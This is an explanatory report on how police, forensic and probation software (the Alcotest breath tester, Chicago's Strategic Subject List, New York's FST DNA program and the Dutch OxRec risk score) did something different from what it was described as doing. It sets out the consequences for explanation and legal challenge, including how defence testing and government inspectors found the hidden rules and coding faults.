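# Explaining AI decisions in law enforcement when a system's stated function differs from what it does

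## Stated function, actual function and the premises of a decision

Police forces, forensic laboratories, probation services and courts use software to measure the alcohol in a driver's breath, compare DNA, search for faces and estimate who will commit a crime. Some of these systems are artificial intelligence in the strict sense, meaning that a program derived their rules from data. Others are plain statistics or code that a programmer wrote line by line. An officer, judge or defendant who wants to know why a system produced a result usually starts from a description of it in a manual, a sales brochure or an expert's testimony, and that description can be wrong.

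Drink-driving cases in New Jersey are a small but unusually well documented example. The Alcotest 7110 is a breath tester that runs hand-written code and contains no AI. It measures alcohol once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, a component that reacts electrically to alcohol. Its maker, Draeger, promoted these as two independent measurements, and several witnesses cited that independence as a reason to trust the device. The New Jersey Supreme Court recounted in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al.* (2008) that a correction routine came to light near the end of a Draeger programmer's testimony. Fuel cells read low as they age, so when the machine detects ageing in a control test, the routine raises the fuel-cell reading towards the infrared one by up to a quarter of the gap between them. If infrared gives 0.100 and the fuel cell 0.092, the fuel-cell figure can go up to 0.094. Independent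 experts had already reviewed the source code without recognising the routine.

The court accepted that this undercut Draeger's marketing but still held that the device was generally reliable, partly because it had correctly measured solutions of known strength. The judges may well have been right about accuracy, since correcting for a worn sensor is sensible engineering. But anyone who was reassured because two independent readings agreed was relying on an agreement that the code had partly produced.

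The *stated function* of a system is what the authority or vendor says it does, in manuals, publications, testimony or law. Its *actual function* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the running system carries out. A *decision premise* is a fact, rule or weighting that, if changed, could change the output.

One premise of the Alcotest is the permitted spread between readings. The device accepts two breath samples only if all four readings fall within that spread, and otherwise requires a third sample. A lower court had misstated the spread, and the State had Draeger program the resulting doubled range into the device, although the State's own expert knew that the court's statement was mathematically wrong. The New Jersey Supreme Court worked through readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, which average 0.086. Under the proper tolerance, the lowest acceptable value is 0.081, so the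 0.080 reading fails and the report cannot prove the offence. With 10 per cent allowed on either side of the average, the lower limit drops to about 0.077 and all four readings pass. The legal limit for drivers was 0.08, and the programmed tolerance determined whether a driver got a third test that might have exonerated them.

### Four places where a gap can open

The outcome people care about is often hard to count, so designers have the system predict a *proxy target*, a measurable substitute such as rearrest for reoffending. The National Data Analytics Solution, a joint project of several English police forces and the National Crime Agency, initially tried to predict who would commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife. In its *Submission to the WMP Ethics Committee July 2020* (2020), the project team favoured dropping the first-offence and weapon conditions because the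 model predicted serious violence in general with better precision. That would change the target substantially. In a replay on historical data, an existing West Midlands scheme against knife crime picked out 65 people, of whom 24 went on to commit serious violence within two years, only eight of them with a knife.

The program itself can also differ from its description. The same team had believed that 54% of the people the model marked as high risk in the West Midlands, and 74% in West Yorkshire, would commit the predicted offence. It then found a flaw in the code and told the committee that the real figure was "significantly lower". The team fixed the flaw, but National Data Analytics Solution (2021) later listed the violence model as paused.

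A model that learns from data can pick up a pattern that nobody programmed or intended. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give the example of Amazon's tool for screening job applications, which the company hoped would be neutral but which systematically disadvantaged women. The same problem can arise with police data. The National Data Analytics Solution kept location out of its earlier models partly because a neighbourhood can be a proxy for ethnicity.

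Finally, officials can use a correct output for something it does not measure. Chicago's Strategic Subject List gave people a statistical score for their chance of being involved in a shooting, without distinguishing likely victims from likely offenders. Yet the Chicago Police Department's *Gang Violence Reduction Strategy* (2015) includes being on the list among the criteria commanders used to choose people for a programme of "Apprehension and Prosecution". Since being shot raised a person's score, it could also bring them closer to prosecution.

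### Code, coefficients and weights

In hand-written software, the premises are in the code. *Source code review*, in which an expert inspects the human-readable program, often under a court's secrecy order, can find them, but it was not enough in New Jersey. Draeger's own expert found a serious memory fault. When a driver gave a third sample, the program had six readings to compare and room for only four, and if the second fuel-cell reading was the lowest, the machine ignored it and reported the next lowest. But the fuel-cell adjustment came to light only through the programmer's testimony. A *validation study*, which tests a system on cases with known answers to justify putting it into service, could easily have missed both. To catch the memory fault, testers would have needed a three-sample test in which the second fuel-cell reading was the lowest. The adjustment, if it works as intended,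 brings a low reading closer to the right answer, so it would not necessarily look like an error.

The premises of a statistical formula are in its coefficients, the fixed numbers that multiply each input. For example, a hypothetical score might start at 300, subtract 5 for each year of age and add 20 for each arrest. A 20-year-old with one arrest would get 220, and a 40-year-old with five arrests would get 200. Anyone who has the formula can see that twenty years of age count as much as five arrests, and can argue about whether they should.

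Chicago's score was broadly this kind of formula. South Side Weekly listed seven inputs, including age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence and past shootings of the person. The police department published the inputs but withheld the formula. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, worked backwards from almost 400,000 released scores and found that age accounted for roughly 89 per cent of their variance. That figure describes how scores differ across the whole list, so it does not establish why any one person scored high. Another input, a "trend in criminal activity" ranging from −8.2 to 7.3, also had a large effect on scores, and the department never explained how it calculated it.

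The official description had a second problem, because it described the system as ranking people "with a criminal record", but Posadas counted 133,474 people in the data, over a third, with no arrest. It is unclear how the formula handled them, since one of its inputs was age at the latest arrest. The published data may have been incomplete or the description may have been wrong, but outsiders could not tell which.

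A trained neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies what it receives by its own weights, adds the results and sends a number to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit known examples. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, put the number of such parameters at many millions. An expert with access to every weight can repeat the calculation exactly on a computer and still be unable to state the reason for the result, because the weights are not named and no single weight represents a statement such as "younger people are riskier". If the network has such a premise, it may be spread over thousands of weights that also have other functions.

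An *interpretable model* is one whose whole calculation a person can read and repeat by hand. The invented score above is interpretable, and so is a short decision tree, which is a branching series of questions. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who would call even a complex tree transparent. Not everyone can understand an interpretable model, though. Gyevnar and colleagues expect that the bare weights of a simple linear formula will mean nothing to most laypeople unless someone explains them.

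Developers offer *after-the-fact explanations* for models that nobody can read. A separate method, or the model itself, generates the explanation after the model has produced its output. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that such explanations may distort the causes of the decision, and that different methods can explain the same data very differently. A *faithful explanation* meets a stricter standard because it names the premises that produced the output, not merely plausible ones. Researchers can test for this by experiment.

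Suppose a Chicago officer had told a 19-year-old that his score was high because of his gang ties. Most people would have found that believable, but his age was the likelier cause, according to Posadas's figures. A press analysis in the AI Incident Database found that gang membership had only a small predictive effect, so proving that he belonged to no gang would hardly have changed his score.

### Secrecy, complexity and missing records

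When a defendant asks for the reason behind an output and gets none, it matters a lot whether a reason exists. Under *secrecy*, someone could give the reason but will not. Chicago's formula is a clear case, and the Chicago Sun-Times and others sued to get it. Freedom-of-information laws are of limited help because they exempt both trade secrets and records compiled for law enforcement, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains. Police software from a private vendor may fall under both exemptions. Cofone and Strandburg argue that courts should not take claims of secrecy at face value, because the people who build and deploy a system may be hiding their own poor choices. They would start with error rates, which a vendor can disclose without revealing the system's design.

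*Complexity* is the condition in which nobody can yet say how a system reached its output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates it from technical illiteracy, which a court can address by appointing an expert. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a system can have so many connections and weights that even people fully competent in principle to understand it cannot do so. A judge cannot order a vendor to provide an explanation that nobody has. But the vendor can still describe the training data, the target and the main design choices, so complexity is a poor reason to withhold those.

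*Missing records* are a separate problem, which Burrell's scheme leaves out. According to Posadas, Chicago officers were told to leave scores out of their arrest reports, which made it hard to trace whether a score had influenced an encounter. Neither a court order nor an advance in computer science can recover a record that was never made. By contrast, the Alcotest's printout listed all six readings correctly even when the final figure was wrong, so the New Jersey court could order the State to recalculate every affected result. Brauneis and Goodman, in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, looked for comparable records elsewhere in American government. According to a summary in MIPLC's *Algorithmic Transparency for Governments*, their study involved 42 records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs, and most governments did not disclose enough for an outsider to judge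 accuracy or fairness. They proposed, among other remedies, that governments create proper records.

### From the stop to supervision

*Contestability* is an affected person's practical ability to challenge an output in front of someone who can overturn it. It depends on information, as *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) stresses, because people cannot meaningfully dispute a decision if they cannot learn why it went against them. It also depends on when the output appears in a criminal case. The tests that follow come from United States law.

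An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone. The American Constitution Society's *The Originalist Road Not Taken in Kansas v. Glover* notes that this is a much lower standard than "more likely than not". If the stop leads to a prosecution, the defendant can ask the judge to exclude the evidence it produced. The prosecution then has to show that reasonable suspicion existed, because the officer acted without a warrant. Someone the police wrongly stop and then release has no criminal case in which to question the software.

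An arrest requires probable cause, a fair basis for believing that the person committed a crime. To challenge a warrant as based on false statements, a defendant must first make a substantial showing that the officer knowingly or recklessly misstated or omitted facts, and that the corrected statement would no longer support probable cause. This test seems badly suited to cases where a system's stated function differs from its actual function, because an officer who honestly repeats a vendor's wrong description has not lied and, in most cases, has not been reckless. Sinha (2024), in *The Automated Fourth Amendment*, analysed numerous state and federal opinions and found that the case law also does not require scrutiny of a technology's reliability when probable cause is assessed.

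The usual safeguard is to call the output an *investigative lead*, information that may direct an inquiry but is not supposed to justify an arrest or prove a fact. Police do not always observe that limit. Fan (2025), in *Suspecting with Data*, describes the arrest of Jorge Molina after a search of location data placed a phone logged into his accounts at the scene of a murder. Police treated the phone's location as evidence of Molina's own and, according to his lawsuit, ignored evidence that his stepfather used his phone and car. Fan would require corroboration before any such arrest. That rule would depend on disclosure because, as Criminal Legal News points out, the defence cannot intelligently contest probable cause when police leave the software out of the case file.

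Formal charges generally require only probable cause. Where a grand jury decides whether to charge, it hears from the prosecutor but not the defence, so the defendant can do little to challenge the software until later in the case.

At trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the judge can demand proof that a method is reliable before admitting its results. At this stage the twenty New Jersey drivers got four months of testimony and, after a second hearing, access to the code. But a list of bad programming is not enough, because a defendant has to find what this report calls a decision premise. The drivers' expert alleged thousands of errors, and the New Jersey Supreme Court set nearly all of them aside as stylistic or theoretical because only the memory fault could produce a wrong result.

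A sentencing judge may consider much information that a jury would never hear. Since *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), due process has forbidden sentences that rest on materially untrue information. A defendant who challenges a sentence on this ground must generally show that the information was false and that the judge relied on it. This test is hard to apply to a risk score. If 60 in 100 people with a given score reoffend, the score is not false merely because this defendant would have been among the other 40.

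The Supreme Court held in *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972) that a parolee facing return to prison must get notice, the evidence against them, a hearing and written reasons, though not the full protections of a trial. A prisoner applying for parole has weaker rights, and Brauneis and Goodman warn that an algorithm can contribute to a refusal for reasons the prisoner will never know.

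## The New York DNA program that discarded data without saying so

New York City's crime laboratory, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, created the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret DNA mixtures from two or three people. Laboratory staff devised the method and outside consultants programmed it. Like the New Jersey breath tester, FST is hand-written software with no machine learning. No defence expert saw its code until 2016.

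The laboratory validated FST on 439 mixtures it had prepared from known contributors, using blood, cheek swabs and handled objects such as pens. In 2010 the state's DNA Subcommittee, which vets the methods of New York laboratories, voted unanimously to recommend the program. Its members had no access to the source code, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The laboratory began using FST in casework in April 2011 but almost immediately took it offline to change the code. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) gives June 2011 as the date of its return, while the laboratory gives July. The laboratory used the altered version in most of about 1,350 investigations, some for the roughly 50 other jurisdictions that sent samples to New York. On 1 January 2017 it switched to STRmix, a commercial program.

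### What a likelihood ratio measures

Forensic scientists compare people at fixed locations in the genome where a short stretch of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies between people, and each variant is called an *allele*. Everyone inherits one allele per location from each parent, so one person has at most two at each location, and a mixture from three people can have up to six. The analyst often cannot tell which alleles came from the same person. In small or degraded samples, an allele may also fail to appear, or a stray DNA fragment may add one that no contributor left.

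FST therefore gave no yes-or-no answer about whether a defendant's DNA was present. It calculated a *likelihood ratio*:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the DNA data, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis (say, that the defendant and one unknown person contributed) and Hd is the defence's (that two unknown people did). A ratio of 100 means that the data are 100 times more probable if the prosecution is right than if the defence is. A ratio below 1 favours the defence, and a ratio of 1 is inconclusive. The probability that the defendant contributed also depends on the other evidence, so the ratio alone doesn't give it. If the other evidence put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against his having contributed, a ratio of 100 would still leave them at 10 to 1 against.

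FST calculated a ratio at each of 15 locations and multiplied the ratios together, assuming that the alleles at one location are statistically independent of those at another. It did this four times, once for each set of allele frequencies from Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic reference populations, and the laboratory reported the lowest result as a precaution. A ratio from 1 to 10 was described as "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, 10 to 100 as "moderate", 100 to 1,000 as "strong" and anything higher as "very strong".

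### The rule that removed a location

Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, explained the 2011 withdrawal in a 2017 affidavit. He wrote that staff had found a problem in the program's mathematics that could skew results and had recoded parts of it, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. The code that the laboratory eventually handed over contains a function named CheckFrequencyForRemoval. For each location, it adds up the frequencies of the observed alleles in a reference population and deletes the location from the calculation if the sum reaches 97 per cent. *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020) confirms that one population is enough to trigger the deletion. The function then removes the location from all four calculations.

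The frequencies of all the alleles at a location cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, but in FST they sometimes did. Matthews and colleagues suggest that stray alleles and the program's minimum frequencies may have caused this. They think the laboratory should have dealt with these inaccuracies openly, but instead it threw out any location where the total came near 100 per cent.

Deleting a location has the same effect as setting its ratio to 1. In an invented case with three locations, the ratios are 10, 5 and 0.02, and their product is 1, which is inconclusive. If the program deletes the location with the ratio of 0.02, the result is 50, which the laboratory would call moderate support for the prosecution's hypothesis. If it instead deletes the location with the ratio of 10, the result is 0.1, which favours the defence more than the full data do.

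Real deletions will usually matter less than this, because the rule only removes locations where the sample already shows nearly all the common alleles. If the observed alleles make up 97 per cent of those in a population, about 94 in 100 people carry no others (0.97 × 0.97), so being one of them is only weak evidence against a defendant. The other six or so have at least one allele that the sample lacks, which would normally count in their favour, but the deletion removes that evidence. This share can be larger in a population other than the one that triggered the rule. If the same alleles make up only 90 per cent of those in the defendant's population, about 19 in 100 people carry an allele that the sample lacks.

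### How the defence found it

For years the laboratory refused to give defence lawyers the code, saying it was proprietary. Judge Valerie Caproni was the first to order disclosure, in the federal case *U.S. v. Johnson* in 2016. Police had found two guns in the flat of Kevin Johnson's former girlfriend, where he sometimes stayed. FST gave a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. ProPublica wrote that the lower figure meant the DNA was "156 times more likely than not" to include Johnson's, which confuses the ratio with the odds that he contributed.

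Accounts differ on how the defence found the function. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* credits a code review by Nathaniel Adams, the defence's expert. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) relies on an email from Adams and says the discovery began with a test. His team ran a validation sample called "Pen B" through its copy of FST and got a different ratio from the one in the laboratory's validation study. They then traced the difference to the function. Both accounts could be true, since the defence had received the program and the code together.

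For Pen B, the deleted locations should have had ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33, which multiply to about 2.2. Deleting them therefore more than halved the final ratio, which would have helped a defendant.

A comment above the function describes what it does, and nobody had tried to hide the function from people reading the code. The comment is slightly inaccurate because it refers to removing alleles, while the function removes the whole location.

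Caproni's order barred the defence from sharing what it had found. Johnson pleaded guilty and received 28 months in prison. ProPublica had requested the code under public-records law, but the medical examiner's office had refused, saying disclosure would endanger its computer security. In September 2017 ProPublica asked Caproni to lift her order. The office did not oppose the motion, which makes it hard to believe the security risk was ever serious. Caproni unsealed the code in October, and ProPublica published it.

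### Running FST with and without the function

Matthews and colleagues then measured the function's effect by running two copies of FST, one as published and one with the function switched off. The second copy only approximates the original version, because the laboratory has never released that version's code. The team included Adams and two lawyers from public defence organisations, so it was not neutral, but it used the laboratory's own validation samples.

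Of the 439 mixtures, 104 (23.7%) lost at least one location. The team compared every mixture with its true contributors, and the laboratory's verbal label changed in 36 of the 1,245 comparisons. For three true contributors, the ratio fell from above 1 to below 1.

To see what could happen to an innocent suspect, the team compared each of 40 affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it. They plotted all four ratios for each comparison and found that the function tended to lower the ratios for true contributors and raise them for non-contributors, which was the wrong direction for both groups.

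The labels, which depend only on the lowest of the four ratios, give a more mixed picture. Out of the 28,000 comparisons with non-contributors, these are the ones in which FST wrongly supported the prosecution's hypothesis:

| Label for a non-contributor | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| Limited support | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate support | 4 | 7 |
| Strong support | 0 | 1 |
| Very strong support | 1 | 1 |
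| Total | 23 | 23 |

The function did not increase the number of false inclusions in this sample. Five results became false inclusions and five stopped being so, though the paper's text counts only four in the second group. The function did make some false inclusions look stronger, and the number labelled moderate or higher rose from five to nine. Matthews and colleagues also point out that their false-inclusion rate, 0.08 per cent, is higher than the 0.03 per cent in the laboratory's study. The function does not explain that difference, since the rate is the same with it switched off. The likelier reason is that they picked different mixtures.

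Among all non-contributors, more labels moved towards exclusion (73) than towards inclusion (43), counting from the paper's table. The evidence that the function disadvantaged innocent people in general is therefore weaker than it appears in the plots, but there is solid evidence that it changed results for particular people.

### Whether the change mattered

In his June 2017 affidavit, Lien said the state commission did not need to review the modification because it "did not affect the methodology of the program". The laboratory also dismissed Adams's criticisms as stylistic and said it would keep defending FST. Lien was right if "methodology" means the general approach of calculating and multiplying likelihood ratios. But the choice of which locations to multiply is a decision premise, and the change affected almost a quarter of the laboratory's own test mixtures. Reviewers probably needed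 to know about the change to judge whether it was important.

Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that anyone deliberately tried to disadvantage the defence. They blame a sloppy fix by people who did not consider how it could affect defendants, and the openly commented code fits that explanation.

Buckleton and colleagues, who develop STRmix, agree from the same plots that the function tended to lower ratios for true contributors and raise them for non-contributors. They call this undesirable but think the effect is small and does not systematically help the prosecution. They cite *Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool*, which describes building a near copy of FST and applying it to simulated three-person mixtures. On average, deleting a location helped the defendant when the mixture showed six alleles there and hurt him when it showed five. Deletion usually helped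 people with rare alleles, for whom a match is strong evidence, and often hurt people with common ones.

Those averages are reassuring about FST as a whole, but a defendant is affected only by his own result. Suppose FST had deleted one location with a ratio of 0.53, the lowest of the Pen B figures, when it calculated Johnson's 156. With that location included, the figure would have been about 83 and the label "moderate" instead of "strong". The same deletion would have made no practical difference to the 66 million.

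### Why validation and testimony missed it

The laboratory changed FST after the validation study, so the study could not reveal the change. Before FST returned to casework, staff ran a "performance check" instead of a new validation. Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*, report that the check compared old and new ratios for only twelve samples, two of which lost a location. The laboratory added four samples to the check in 2013, none of which lost a location.

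Even repeating the whole study might not have revealed the change. Scientists generally hold that a DNA mixture has no single true likelihood ratio, so a tester cannot say that a result of 50 is wrong because it should have been 30. A tester can check whether contributors mostly score above 1 and non-contributors mostly score below it. By that measure, FST did as well on the 28,000 non-contributor comparisons with the function as without it. Comparing the old and new versions sample by sample would have revealed the change immediately, and the defence did roughly that when it reran Pen B.

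Expert testimony did not reveal the deletion rule because the witnesses described the published method, which used every location. FST's two creators testified for the prosecution in *People v. Collins*, a Brooklyn case with hearings in 2013, when the altered code had been in use for two years. An expert can describe a design honestly and still be wrong about what the program does. The defence lawyers had no reason to ask about a deletion rule, because FST didn't warn the user when it applied the rule and no case report mentioned it. They had the validation data, which the laboratory had produced on paper in 2012 after litigation, but no copy of the program to run it through.

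The judge in *Collins*, Mark Dwyer, excluded FST anyway. New York courts apply the *Frye* test, which requires a scientific method to be generally accepted among the relevant scientists, and he found that FST was not. He excluded it again in 2017 and explained why two years later, in an opinion FindLaw publishes as *People v. Thompson*. He called FST a "black box" and objected that the laboratory had validated it with almost no involvement from outside scientists. But his main concern was the assumed number of contributors to the DNA mixture, a premise that was never secret. An analyst had to estimate this number before running FST, which used it for both hypotheses. Jurors did not learn how likely the estimate was to be right or how a different number would have affected the result.

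The assumed number of contributors could matter a great deal, as the cases of two defendants before him showed. FST gave a ratio of 52.4 million for Johnnie Jackson, assuming three contributors. A later STRmix analysis put the number at four, more than FST could handle. For David Seepersad, FST gave 172 million assuming two contributors, and STRmix gave a ratio many orders of magnitude higher assuming three. So an expert who knew every line of FST's code would still have needed to question the number of contributors, which a person had judged before the program ran.

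Most trial judges disagreed with Dwyer and admitted FST results. The state's highest court later ruled in *People v. Williams* that the trial judge should have held a *Frye* hearing on FST, although the New York Appellate Digest notes that the court considered the error harmless. The court also sent Tyrone Wortham's case back for such a hearing, Criminal Legal News reports.

### Reading the code or running the program

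Buckleton and colleagues draw a different lesson from FST than the defence lawyers do. They describe 18 faults in DNA programs already in service, and say that all were found by testing or using the software rather than by formal code review. Their best example is EuroForMix, whose code is public. For one person who had contributed to a four-person mixture, it gave a likelihood ratio of about 0.02, while STRmix gave one above 10¹⁹. The researchers knew which part of the code was at fault but still needed its developer to explain the mistake.

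They sell a rival program and so have an interest in limiting outside code review, but they are probably right that reading code alone misses a lot. The New Jersey reviewers had missed the Alcotest's fuel-cell adjustment in the same way. But in the FST case, the defence could run its test only because a court had made the laboratory hand over the program, and the defence needed the code to find out why the numbers differed. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) recounts how the makers of TrueAllele, another DNA program, offered validation studies in place of code access, which the court in *State v. Pickett* rejected. Other papers, including *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), argue for independent testing by people who are trying to make the software fail.

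The medical examiner's office says it moved to STRmix because FBI standards were changing, not because of any deficiency in FST. STRmix's makers counted 91 American laboratories using it in March 2025 and more than 690,000 cases worldwide, according to *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026). STRmix has also had faults, which its developers list publicly. In December 2014 a laboratory in Queensland, Australia, noticed that two ways of running the same comparison gave slightly different ratios. The developers released a corrected version within two weeks. The fault had slightly changed the ratio in 23 Queensland cases, and new statements went out in each.

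In September 2017, defence lawyers asked New York's state inspector general to investigate thousands of old cases that had relied on FST or another disputed DNA technique. She had no power over the courts, but Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases* explains that a finding of flaws could have led them to revisit convictions. By then, the altered version of FST had entered and left service, and the laboratory had not told any defendant that the program could delete part of the evidence.

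## The Dutch reoffending score with swapped formulas

Defence lawyers could not find FST's deletion rule until a court gave them the program. The Dutch probation service predicted reoffending with a formula that anyone could look up in a scientific journal, but its software implemented the formula incorrectly for about seven years before government inspectors read the code.

The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) estimates how likely someone is to reoffend within one or two years, using a new conviction as a proxy for reoffending. From 2018, staff at the three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service used it when advising prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders. They ran it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the tool in 2025 and concluded in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms",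 2026) that the service had never applied it correctly.

### From thirteen answers to a percentage

A probation officer enters thirteen characteristics: sex, age, length of detention, whether the current offence is violent, earlier violent convictions, marital status, education, employment, income, neighbourhood deprivation score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. The program adds up the coefficients for each answer. In the calculation for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117.

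In *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016) derived the coefficients from the records of 37,100 people released from Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the rate of an event.

The Dutch service asked the developers to test OxRec on Dutch data before adopting it. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, applied it to 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation, all assessed in 2011 or 2012. OxRec predicted far too many new offences, because 44 per cent of the Dutch prisoners reoffended within two years, against 59 per cent in Sweden. The developers therefore adjusted it and published separate formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. For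 any new offence within two years, both have this form:

risk = 1 − S^exp(k × (total − 0.0392))

S is the share of people expected to stay free of a new conviction when the part in brackets is zero. The factor k shrinks the total because the characteristics separated reoffenders from others less sharply in the Netherlands than in Sweden. For prisoners, S is 0.4450 and k is 0.8604. For non-prisoners, S is 0.5612 and k is 0.7741. For the same total, the prisoner formula gives a higher risk except in the very lowest cases.

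This adjustment changes the baseline and shrinks the total, so the predicted risk percentage falls by a different proportion for different people. Even the Inspectorate describes it slightly wrongly, writing that the developers multiplied everyone's predicted risk by a constant.

OxRec also labels each risk. A risk of any reoffending is "low" below 30 per cent, "medium" from 30 to 50 per cent and "high" above that. For violent reoffending, the cut-offs are 10 and 30 per cent.

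### Three faults in the software

The inspectors checked the source code, its version history and the design documents, and found three faults that had been there since 2018. The most serious was that the software swapped the two formulas. It used the prisoner formula for people who had not been detained, which overstated their risk, and the non-prisoner formula for detainees, which understated theirs.

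The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. This error alone would have given them the wrong formula, but because the formulas were swapped, they got the correct one, for prisoners. This may be a large group, since 76 per cent of the prisoners in the Dutch validation data had served less than six months.

The remaining fault was a wrong number in the calculation for any reoffending. A drug problem should add 0.571 to the total, but the software added 0.512, so it underestimated the risk for everyone with a drug problem.

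Suppose a man with a drug problem has never been detained, and his coefficients add up to −0.7, including the correct 0.571 for drugs. Subtracting 0.0392 gives −0.7392, and multiplying by 0.7741 gives −0.5722. The exponential of that is 0.5643. Raising 0.5612 to the power of 0.5643 gives 0.722, so his risk of reoffending within two years is 27.8 per cent. This is close to the average for the Dutch non-prisoners, 28 per cent of whom reoffended. The faults change his result as follows:

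| Calculation | Two-year risk | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 27.8% | Low |
| Wrong drug coefficient only | 26.8% | Low |
| Swapped formulas only | 34.9% | Medium |
| Both faults, as in the software | 33.5% | Medium |

The judge would have read that this man had a medium risk of reoffending, when the published formula put him in the low band. For someone with the same total who had been detained for more than six months, the software would have understated the risk, giving 26.8 per cent and labelling it low when it should have been 34.9 per cent.

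The swap could also produce labels that non-prisoners should rarely receive. Fazel and colleagues found that very few non-prisoners had a predicted risk above 50 per cent under the correct formula. The prisoner formula reaches that level at a much lower total.

### Swedish coefficients for Dutch suspects

Even with correct code, OxRec would not have been a good fit for the people it scored. Fazel and colleagues had warned in the Swedish study that its accuracy would probably fall the more a population differed from Swedish prisoners. They also wrote that the tool had low accuracy for individuals and did not justify preventive detention. The Dutch service used it on people who had never been in prison, including suspects who had not been convicted.

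The Inspectorate found that the Dutch definitions also differed from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 characteristics. In Sweden, having a job meant doing at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and looking after children. A coefficient estimated for paid work may not hold for a parent at home whom Dutch staff recorded as having a job.

Two characteristics from the Swedish formula were missing. One was migration background, which the Dutch service left out because using it would have conflicted with the constitution's ban on discrimination. The developers kept the other coefficients unchanged and gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the coefficient for migration background, because 30.75 per cent of the Swedish prisoners were migrants. This produced the 0.0392 in the formula.

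The coefficient is negative, so having a migration background lowered a person's score in Sweden. Spreading this effect over everyone gives people with a migration background a slightly higher risk than the full formula would, and everyone else a slightly lower one. For the man in the example, the published formula gives a risk about 1.6 percentage points too high if he has a migration background and 0.7 points too low if he does not. So a change meant to prevent discrimination may have slightly raised the scores of the people it was supposed to protect. This assumes the Swedish pattern holds in the Netherlands, which the validation study could not check because it had no data on migration background.

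The other missing characteristic was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch data did not record it, so the developers set it to absent for everyone, and staff had no way to enter it. The Inspectorate points out that people with such an illness therefore score too low. According to the notes beside the published formulas, this omission concerns violent reoffending.

Fazel and colleagues argued that using the same value for everyone in place of a missing characteristic does not matter once the baseline has been updated. That is true of the average across a group, which is what a validation study mostly examines, but not of a particular defendant with psychosis. The Inspectorate preferred re-estimating all the coefficients, since each depends on which others are in the formula. The service could have done this with the data it had collected since 2018.

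### How well the formula ranks people

Researchers usually check such a score in two ways. The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures how well it ranks people. If we pick at random one person who reoffended and one who did not, the AUC is the probability that the reoffender had the higher score. A coin toss would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. *Calibration* measures how closely the predicted risks match actual reoffending rates. If 100 people each have a predicted risk of 20 per cent and only 10 reoffend, the score overestimates the risk, even though its ranking may be excellent.

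OxRec's AUC for violent reoffending in Sweden was 0.75 over one year and 0.76 over two. Among Dutch prisoners it was 0.68 over two years. On the scale the Inspectorate uses, that is a drop from "reasonable" to "limited". Some decline seems normal when the tool is used in another country. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured an AUC of 0.71 in England. The developers point to competing tools that did worse in field studies, including one with an AUC of 0.55 among released prisoners.

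The label "high" can mislead even when the formula works as intended. Of the Dutch prisoners in the "high" band, whose predicted risk of violence was above 30 per cent, only 27 per cent were convicted of a violent offence within two years.

Measuring the AUC within each group would probably not have revealed the swap. Both formulas turn a higher total into a higher risk, so non-prisoners stay in the same order whichever one the software uses. A calibration check on recent cases would have been more likely to reveal it, because non-prisoners would have reoffended noticeably less often than predicted. The service never did one after 2018. The developers' validation could not have revealed it, because they calculated the scores in their own statistical software, not in the program probation officers used.

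### How many labels were wrong

To estimate the combined effect of the software faults and the two missing characteristics, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated the risk for each one twice, once correctly and once as the probation service's software did it, and compared the labels:

| Type of reoffending | Correct label | Label too low | Label too high |
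|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

For any reoffending, the software underestimated the risk in 75 per cent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it overestimated the risk, it did so by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points. The errors for violent reoffending were much smaller because the prisoner and non-prisoner formulas for it are more alike.

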